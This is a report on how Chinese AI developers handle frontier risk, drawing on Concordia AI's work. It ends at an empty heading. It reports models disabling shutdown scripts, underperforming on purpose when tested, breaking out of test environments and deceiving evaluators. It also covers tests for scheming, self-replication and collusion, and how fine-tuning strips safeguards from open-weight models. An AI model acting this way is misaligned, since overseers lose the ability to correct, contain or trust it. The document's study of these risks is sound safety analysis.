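# Concordia AI on the frontier safety practice of Chinese AI developers

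## Concordia AI, its reports and the rules Chinese developers must follow

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It has published the *State of AI Safety in China* report series and an English-language newsletter since 2023, and has tested models itself since 2025. It focuses on frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI models. The main concerns are models helping with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop.

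Chinese regulators check a public chatbot's outputs, including their political content, before a company may launch it. The check barely covers frontier risk, so developers largely decide for themselves how to handle it. Concordia's reports record those decisions. How far to trust the reports depends partly on who Concordia is. Telling which practices are voluntary requires knowing what the state already mandates.

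### Who writes the reports

Brian Tse is Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng oversees its international work (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Ng studied at the London School of Economics and Peking University and joined the writing team of the international scientific report on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the introduction to Carnegie Council's interview with Tse and Ng, *The State of AI Safety in China*.

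Concordia AI has disclosed only a little about its funding. In its first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, it described itself as independent of governments and political groups and said it took no funds from them. Its fullest disclosure is on a slide near the end of the second edition of its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). There it repeats the claim and adds that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, none of them connected with writing the report. It does not name the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them is also one of the developers under discussion.

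Its audience is largely foreign. After the first edition, Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of Western AI developers. In October 2026 a delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and met technology companies in New York and Washington. According to Maxwell, Ng said that American researchers wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks, and whether China would slow down if the United States did.

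Concordia also takes part in the field it describes. It advises on policy inside China and runs its own forum at the state-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai. By May 2024, it held the post of deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which later announced the main domestic safety pledge by Chinese companies. Concordia has also written a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group of the national cybersecurity standards committee (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*).

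Concordia's staff read the Chinese documents in the original and know many of the people who draft them, which few foreign analysts can match. But Concordia also has a stake in the standing of bodies whose work it reports on, and it has reasons to be polite because it depends on access in Beijing. It has still been critical at times. In the 2024 edition it wrote that the alliance committee on which it sat had built a safety benchmark mainly about content and data security, and it called companies' internal governance largely a black box. Any bias is more likely to be in emphasis than in facts, since most of its claims rest on public documents that others can look up.

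### The editions and how Concordia compiles them

The first edition appeared on October 23, 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. This was shortly before the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where Tse handed it to other attendees. It was about 160 pages long, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduced its executive summary, and was meant to explain Chinese policy, diplomacy and technical research on AI safety to foreigners. The second edition, 107 slides dated May 14, 2024, updated the first with chapters on technical research, international and domestic governance, company and industry practice, expert views and public opinion.

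Early in 2025, Concordia AI published *AI Safety in China* (2025), a shorter review covering 2024. It kept five of those subjects and left out public opinion, on which Concordia had already complained of poor polls. The 2023 report's chapter on companies had examined how laboratories made their models safe. Because companies disclosed so little about internal practice, the 2024 review instead covered their public commitments, the projects of industry associations and what executives said at conferences. The two chapters therefore use different kinds of evidence, and some of any apparent improvement between them may come from that change.

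A third full edition followed in 2025, and a fourth, with an interactive companion website, on July 14, 2026. Concordia AI covers developments between editions in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter began as a fortnightly and, according to its archive, reached its thirty-first regular brief on October 29, 2026. It also publishes longer analyses and conference specials between briefs.

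Concordia works mostly by collecting material. It keeps public databases of Chinese AI policy documents, technical safety papers, safety evaluations (more than 40 by the end of 2024) and unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts. It includes a paper only if Chinese authors contributed substantially and the paper studies large models or AI for science, which excludes much safety work on smaller models. It classes a research group as a key group if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three such papers.

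Rules for inclusion affect the totals. The list of key groups shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because Concordia AI had made its criteria stricter, even though research was growing. The list had grown to 24 by December 2024 under the same criteria.

Concordia's scope follows that of the British summit: highly capable general-purpose models, plus narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Concordia leaves out autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's data or the buildings where it runs. The security exclusion is hard to apply to Chinese sources because the term 人工智能安全 covers both safety (harm that AI causes) and security (attacks on AI). Where the context doesn't show which is meant, Concordia writes "AI safety/security". The choice of translation can carry political weight. When the Communist Party's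 leadership called in July 2024 for oversight systems to ensure the 安全 of AI, the official English version used "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had used "security".

安全 also has a third, political meaning that neither "safety" nor "security" conveys well. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), an outside critique, argues that the Party's political goals remain central to the state's idea of safe AI, and that parts of that idea are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese company that reports heavy spending on 安全 may be paying for censorship, data protection or defences against bioweapons misuse. Concordia's narrow scope is a sensible response, provided that it sorts each company statement by meaning before counting it as evidence about frontier risk.

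### What a company must do before release

In an October 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) described Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulation to softer measures such as voluntary standards. For developers of large models, the binding regulation is the Interim Measures for generative AI services of July 2023. Anyone who offers the public a chatbot or an image generator must register it with the government, a procedure known as filing. Concordia thinks filing resembles a licensing regime, and the steps involved support that comparison.

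The company begins with a safety assessment. It tests the model with a bank of questions on the risks that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, listed in a technical document of February 2024. It then gives the cyberspace regulators access to the model before release to verify its performance. The provincial cyberspace authority must approve first, then the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before the service goes on the register. Concordia AI takes this sequence from a Chinese consulting company and other analysts.

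Baidu, Zhipu AI and ByteDance had entries on the register by August 31, 2023. By March 2024 the register held at least 117 generative AI products, including theirs. Concordia counted 238 new systems in 2024 and 302 in total since the rules took effect. These counts cover only services that passed, so they don't show how many applicants failed, withdrew or changed their models to get through.

The February 2024 document sets out what a company has to test. Concordia first called it a national standard, but in the later review described it as a technical document on its way to becoming one. Most of it concerns where the training data came from, what they contain and what the model outputs. For example, a developer has to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% of them must comply. Forbidden content includes violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial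 wrongdoing.

TC260 named deception, self-replication and use in cyberattacks or in biological or chemical weapons as "long-term" risks, but Concordia AI found no concrete measures against any of them. A model could pass every content test and still give effective help with a pathogen, or behave differently when it detects a test, because the filing tests are not designed to catch either problem. The duty also applies only to public services, not to models that a company runs solely for its own staff.

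Still, filing gives the state routine access to models before release, which regulators in most countries lack. Concordia pointed out in 2024 that the regime lets officials practise with tools they could later use to address frontier risk. They could do so within the existing procedure by changing only the questions.

Other binding rules relate less directly to frontier safety. In 2023 the government finalized an ethics review process that covers research and development of certain AI applications, but in May 2024 Concordia could find little information on how companies carry it out. In 2026 the authorities banned AI partners for minors, according to the title of Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. That ban protects users from a product and has little to do with frontier risk.

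### Guidance on frontier risk

The Chinese state has written about frontier risk at length, but not in law. Its main text on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued around every September since 2024. TC260 is formally part of the Standardization Administration, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) places it under the CAC, which guided work on the framework. The framework does not require developers to file anything.

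In version 1.0 of the framework, published in September 2024, TC260 discussed the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control. It called in fairly general terms for more research on making models explainable, the tracking and sharing of safety incidents, and international cooperation on standards. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre jointly released version 2.0 in 2025. It kept the structure of version 1.0, which classifies risks and sets out technical countermeasures and governance measures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as the CAC's way of staying influential without new binding law. Analysts at Carnegie thought that version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

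Version 3.0 is much more specific about loss of control. The government released it on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists among the risks inherent in models that they may seize system privileges without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, underperformed on purpose once they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that this may outpace human control.

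TC260 now expects more of developers. It wants separate safety responsibilities for those who build models, provide services and use them, and precautions graded by a system's use, intelligence and scale. The document includes guidelines for model research and development and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. TC260 also notes a weakness that directly concerns many Chinese companies: users can strip the safeguards from an open-source model, and its developer cannot then repair every copy.

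In the framework, TC260 still calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority". Its list of risks includes both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls on chips, which reflects the breadth of 安全, a word that means both "safety" and "security".

Voluntary guidance of this kind can become binding in practice. The February 2024 document began as a technical text from the same committee and later supplied the criteria for a compulsory test. TC260 has been preparing further standards. A draft list of January 2025 included some on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks, and the committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety. The vice-chairs of its AI safety working group come from the emergency response centre, a police research institute, an information security testing centre and CAICT. A company that adopts the framework's advice today goes beyond the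 content rules, and may also be preparing for a future inspection.

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry, and several of its former leaders have become government officials. It publishes research on AI risk, tests models and works closely with the AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. In April 2024 CAICT and the alliance launched the benchmark that Concordia found to be mostly about content, though it also had questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model shows "anti-humanity" leanings. CAICT gives loss of control less weight than TC260's latest text does. In a report that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises, CAICT ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

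Companies may register by invitation for CAICT's 2026 safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT answers to a ministry.

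## How Concordia's account moved from passive labs to public commitments

In October 2023, Concordia AI made its first assessment of what Chinese developers did about severe risks beyond what the state required. It found that they took a largely "passive approach" to governing themselves, according to the executive summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The safety tests that companies disclosed mostly measured truthfulness and toxicity, not frontier risk.

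Three years later, Concordia reported a staged model release by one Chinese company and limits on cyber offence at another. This change came partly from the companies themselves and partly from what Concordia counted as evidence.

### From disclosed tests to signatures

In May 2024 Concordia could still examine how companies had made particular models safe, because three developers had just published some details. It concluded that they "appear to have taken little action on frontier AI safety". The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory claimed that a new training method reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, but did not explain how it measured the reduction. The startup Zhipu AI described training its ChatGLM models on human feedback, but it used "safety" to mean avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. DeepSeek named alignment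 with human values as the goal for its V2 model but discussed no tests against a safety benchmark.

Concordia AI found that Chinese developers had done more thinking about frontier safety than practice of it. Alibaba and Tencent had published long reports on frontier risk over the winter, and Concordia knew of no earlier major report on the subject from a Chinese developer. Baidu's security team had written about red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. The team presented red-teaming mainly as a way to meet China's content rules, but also described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological misuse.

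The boldest claim came from Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president at Ant Group, who said nearly 20% of the company's large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Concordia could not verify the figure, though it noted that Ant employees had led the writing of an international standard on security testing for language models. The 2024 edition therefore supports the claim that some companies had begun to study frontier risk, but not that they tested for it.

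The 2024 review is more favorable. Concordia AI wrote that Chinese companies had "demonstrated willingness" to make public safety commitments, but that implementation remained unclear. Because Concordia AI judged public commitments instead of internal practice, a company could come out better than in 2023 by signing a commitment, even if it had changed nothing inside its laboratory. The review includes one measure that does not depend on company promises. The number of private company labs with a steady output of frontier safety papers rose from two in May 2024 to five by the end of the year.

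The third edition, released in July 2025, covered May 2024 to June 2025. During that period, Concordia called the main domestic pledge the "strongest collective position yet on AI safety by Chinese industry" in its newsletter (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). Some evidence of implementation came out in July 2025, but Concordia found it "relatively generic".

Around the time of the fourth edition in July 2026, the newsletter began to focus on individual companies. In September, Concordia AI covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and in October it covered ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Actions like these are better evidence than any signed commitment that companies are moving beyond content compliance. They don't amount to a general trend, and in Concordia's own tests in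 early 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### What company leaders said

Executives began speaking about extreme risks before their companies promised much. In March 2024 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in Beijing by Chinese and Western experts that named five red lines for AI: replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed, in a personal capacity. Several prominent people, including 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or money for safety. The minimums they proposed ranged from 10% to 20%.

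That June the heads of four startups discussed safety at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI. Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot's chief executive spoke of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhipu's chief executive pointed to the international pledge his company had signed a month earlier, and the head of ModelBest talked about robots and end users. Concordia took the remarks as a sign that leaders increasingly acknowledged frontier risk, which is fair if they are taken as acknowledgement and nothing more. Baichuan and Moonshot, whose chief executives gave the starkest warnings, were not among the 17 companies that signed the domestic pledge six months later.

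### The two pledges

The international pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three by early 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

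The domestic pledge followed on December 24, 2024, when the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) announced that 17 companies had agreed to a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) listed them by their registered names, so in the English translation DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and ByteDance's cloud business as "Beijing Volcano Engine". Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and 01.AI also signed. Most of the six clauses in the alliance's text have a counterpart in the Seoul text.

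| Clause | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | Name a leader for safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source releases | Assign responsibility and resources; set thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them |
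| II. Testing | Red-team models before release or update, with priority for reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | Red-team for severe and novel threats; assess risks throughout a model's life |
| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, control access, prevent "unauthorized outputs" | No matching clause |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders |
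| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, uses and limits | Report capabilities, limits and inappropriate uses; publish a safety framework |
| VI. Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; share the findings; help with society's most pressing challenges | Give priority to research on societal risks; help with the world's greatest challenges |

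The resemblance is too close to be chance, and extends even to the closing promise to use AI on major social problems. The Seoul requirements on frontier risk are much stricter, though. Concordia observed that the Seoul text puts more weight on defining critical thresholds, and the first row shows why that matters. A Seoul signatory must say in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release, and must not release a model that meets that description, whereas an AIIA signatory chooses its own "baseline" and accepts no duty to stop.

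The domestic text names ordinary commercial fields for testing and omits biology, chemistry and cyberattack. A company could fully honour the second clause by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal answers, and could read "unauthorized outputs" in the third as leaked customer data or forbidden political speech. The clearest reference to loss of control is "uncontrollable elements", in a list that begins with bias. The text permits and mildly encourages work on frontier risk, but it would be hard to show that a company had breached it by addressing only content and data security.

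### The 2025 reissue and the agent pledge

CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluation. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the two best-known American safety frameworks. Concordia saw this as a sign of "serious implementation intentions", but those intentions were CAICT's, and it was still unclear what the companies would do.

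The answers came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a revised text. The new sponsor was the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, including CAICT. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

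Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) compared the two versions of the commitments. The first five clauses had not changed. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, which brought it closer to the Seoul text. But it no longer mentioned agents or robots, and it did not define the frontier risks. A seventh clause committed companies to take part in international safety discussions.

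CAICT and the alliance also published 43 short summaries of common practices on a website. These were the "relatively generic" disclosures, and they revealed little about what any single company did. This was the exercise's most telling result for judging frontier practice. A body the companies had reason to satisfy had asked them for specifics, and the public still received a list of good practices without company names.

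The website also listed five new signatories: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. These companies make phones or telecoms equipment or sell cybersecurity products. None is a leading developer of large models, so adding them did little to extend the pledge to frontier AI. Concordia describes the five as joining the original 17 signatories, which included DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The two accounts could both be right if the website kept the 2024 names and DeepSeek did not sign again, but in that case the website overstates support for the revised text.

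In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety, led by the AIIA. Concordia AI mentioned them briefly in an item on OpenClaw, an agent program that was spreading quickly in China and had drawn warnings from several government bodies. It did not give the terms or name the companies, so its account shows little more than that the alliance had taken up agent safety before the wave of official warnings in March. The alliance later collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests, and this work may matter more than the pledge.

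### Are the pledges voluntary?

No law requires companies to sign any of these texts, and Concordia has noted that the AIIA commitments lack binding enforcement. It is less clear whether a Chinese company can comfortably refuse an alliance under government oversight. CAICT collects the commitments, and Concordia describes it as central to technical standards and evaluations as well. At the Shanghai launch, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, said that the association behind the reissue had been founded "with the support of the government".

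China Media Project adds that 10 of the 17 original signatories contributed to the state's content standards. It argues that the Party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists, and warns foreigners not to let hopes of common ground obscure this. It disputes the view of Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had pointed to the shared language on red-teaming, transparency and safety organisation, and suggested that the Chinese text could prepare the way for common industry practice worldwide.

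The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Two governments sponsored the Seoul commitments as well, so state sponsorship alone cannot make a pledge involuntary. Some important companies also stayed out. Moonshot, for example, is on neither the 2024 list nor the 2025 one and has continued to release models, so if the alliance invited it, it could evidently decline. The signatories seem to have had two audiences in mind, since the preamble of the AIIA text refers to earning the trust of "the global community" and also repeats the Party's formula about high-level security supporting high-quality development.

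Companies may also influence the state. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators commonly put political or industry interests ahead of their stated goals, and cites Concordia's 2025 edition on how the regulators enforce AI rules. On that view, a company that helps write a standard is serving its own interests as much as complying with the state.

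China Media Project's count is therefore weak evidence that the companies were coerced, but good evidence of what the commitments mean. Companies that helped to write the content standards already have teams, question banks and procedures for 安全 in the political sense, and the AIIA clauses are worded loosely enough for them to present this work as fulfilling the commitments. The commitments are legally voluntary, but the companies did not draw them up by themselves, and the state already required some of what they do under them.

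### Zhipu AI and the test of fulfilment

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline and called for a document. Zhipu is the natural test case among Chinese companies because it signed first, its chief executive publicized this, and he had personally endorsed the five red lines. It also had little published safety work to build on. Shortly before Seoul, this consisted of the ChatGLM paper's treatment of harmful and controversial content. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said he was working on "superalignment", meaning methods to keep very capable AI in line with human values, but the company had released no research on it.

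Zhipu's framework under the Seoul commitments was due by February 10, 2025, when the Paris summit opened. In December 2024 the company had also signed the AIIA commitments, which set no deadlines. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had fulfilled them.

AI Frontiers fairly called compliance outside China "patchy". About a dozen signatories there, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and others had not. But no Chinese signatory had published one. A published framework does not prove that a company follows it, but it gives outsiders something to hold the company to. The nearest Chinese equivalent came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed at Seoul and wrote its framework with Concordia's help.

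Zhipu's most relevant action since its Seoul promise is the staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Safety frameworks exist to govern decisions like holding a model back for a time. But the promise was to publish the criteria beforehand, so that others could tell whether a company had kept to them, and a single release decision does not fulfill it.

Overall, disclosure had improved little by the autumn of 2026. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found published safety results for only 3.6% of the models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). But Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column of December 1, that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as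 a sideshow.

DeepSeek never signed at Seoul, but it later commissioned and paid for a safety evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Concordia published in November 2026. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, the two sides fixed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. An outside test with published results is a more concrete form of transparency than a signature or anything in the 43 summaries. The arrangement also makes DeepSeek a paying client of an organization that reports on its conduct.

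## Safety frameworks and release decisions at Chinese developers

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI presents it as a guideline for any developer of general-purpose models. The framework is based on the "45-degree law" that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed at the previous year's conference. Under this law, safety should improve in proportion to capability, with yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

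### How the Shanghai framework works

AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks the framework covers into four kinds by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgments in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when institutions cannot keep up with the technology's widespread adoption.

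A developer following the framework goes through six stages. It identifies the risks, sets thresholds for them, and analyses the model for signs that it has crossed a threshold. It then evaluates the result by placing the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and mitigates the risk until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the last stage, governance, the developer makes particular people in the organisation answerable for the other five.

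A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning by marking a concrete scenario that could lead to it. To draw the lines, the developer breaks each threat into three parts: the deployment environment (where the model runs and who oversees it), the threat source (whoever or whatever sets off the harm), and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen). A benchmark score measures only the enabling capability, so a score that is tolerable in a closely monitored service could be dangerous in a model that anyone can alter.

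A green-zone model can go into routine use with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone it must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

The two organisations published version 2.0 in July 2026. According to a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), version 2.0 has the same six stages and sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on identity checks for users, input and output filters on the developer's service, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. All three work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

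### One risk from scenario to decision

Suppose the risk is that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The threat source is a malicious outsider, and the deployment environment is a service that the outsider can use with little supervision. One enabling capability is finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, which lowers a technical barrier for people who lack that skill.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) tested 18 models on their ability to fix laboratory protocols, their knowledge of dangerous biology, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. It gave their ability to fix protocols the same low risk rating as their hacking. It rated their hazardous knowledge as a higher risk, the same as persuasion, for which most models were in the yellow zone. The laboratory concluded that it could not rule out the yellow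 zone for most models on biological risk, and that it would need detailed threat modelling to make a firmer claim.

A cautious developer would treat that as a yellow result, and so add safeguards and restrict access. But 13 of the 18 models, including all eight Chinese ones, were already open for download, so their developers could no longer restrict access to them.

### What the laboratory found in 18 models

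The tests covered models available by July 10, 2025. The Chinese models came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the tested models crossed a red line.

| Risk area | What the tests measured | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | None past the yellow line |
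| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | Yellow zone possible for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to follow the set goal while secretly pursuing another | None past the yellow line |
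| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually fallen in newer models. Its green result for hacking is now badly out of date. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 had come close to American models at hacking. An updated technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), had added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a method that pits attacking and defending systems against each other to repair software flaws automatically.

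The framework and test results are weak evidence of company practice. Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed and not a leading commercial developer, and it mostly tested models built by others. Alibaba has no duty to act when the laboratory places an Alibaba model in the yellow zone. Concordia co-wrote the framework, and its technical staff contributed to the test report. Its own newsletter then called the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks. Still, anyone can compare the published results with the published thresholds, whereas the industry pledge of December 2024 is too loosely worded for such a comparison.

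### Which companies have a framework of their own

By the end of 2026 Zhipu appeared to be the only one of seven large commercial developers with its name on a published framework for frontier risk. The other six are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent had earlier published long studies of frontier risk, but these were research and did not cover what either company would do if a model proved dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an American organisation that evaluates models, lists twelve companies with such policies. They include Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

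Three Zhipu staff and five people from Concordia wrote Zhipu's document, the open-weight companion to version 2.0. They published it in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline Zhipu had accepted at Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a useful standard of comparison. Company frameworks usually specify how the developer identifies and assesses risks, its thresholds and mitigations, when it will pause, and who is in charge.

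The companion document covers all of these, some in little detail. Its risk identification section covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control and systemic risks, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. That is a fair choice for a companion text, but it means a reader looking for Zhipu's policy on loss of control has to turn to version 2.0, which Zhipu did not write.

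The document also takes its red and yellow lines from version 2.0, and it adds societal resilience to the three parts of the threat analysis. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for example through good cyber defences or mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the combined danger from environment, threat source and capability exceeds what society can absorb. The reasoning is sensible, but the test is a "holistic judgment" with no numerical threshold, so a company eager to release could argue that defenders were ready, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

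The document says that a developer should suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a red line. But this advice is for developers in general, and Zhipu does not commit to following it. The document is therefore better described as a serious technical guide with Zhipu's name on it than as Zhipu's safety policy.

The wider pattern fits what an Asia Society delegation heard in Shanghai that summer. The society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter, not as a research priority of its own. Several people told the delegation that American limits on computing power left the laboratories with less for testing. That could explain thin evaluations, but it is a poor explanation for missing frameworks, since writing down thresholds and naming a responsible executive takes hardly any computing power.

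### What remains of a safeguard after an open release

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights (trained parameters) of their best models, so anyone can download, run and change them. *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, a Concordia AI analysis of September 30, 2026, examines how China weighs the risks of this practice against the benefits. The document with Zhipu, published about six weeks later, covers the technical side.

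A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for abuse, block accounts and fix a fault for every user at once, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate programs, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. A model's training to refuse harmful requests remains after the download, but an attacker can undo it by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a small number of harmful examples, which the model itself can be induced to write. Users who mean no harm can also weaken the refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary data.

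"Unlearning" techniques, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, tend to hide it instead, and researchers have broken some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues have more confidence in filtering hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing material through a search tool or in the prompt.

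Size gives some protection, because few people have the computers and expertise to retrain the largest models. But a single capable team can strip the safeguards and repost the altered model, and people with no technical skill can then download it.

Tse and colleagues want developers to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to test the most harmful version an attacker could make, by fine-tuning their own model for harm before release and measuring what it can then do. China's compulsory filing procedure checks a public service as the company offers it, so passing is weak evidence that an altered copy of the model is safe.

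The risk added by an open release also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues would give the heaviest scrutiny to open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests to those that match them, and light treatment to those well below. The scheme does not clearly cover models slightly behind the best closed ones, the case that matters most for China. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in this range, only a few months behind the leading American models. A closed model of similar ability is also a weak baseline if its owner monitors users and can cut them off. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and ask developers to review the total periodically.

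So far the government has let companies release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, and points to the influence China gains when people around the world build on its models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* expects that Beijing may introduce graded controls, which could limit open releases of the strongest models.

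### The staged release of GLM-5.3

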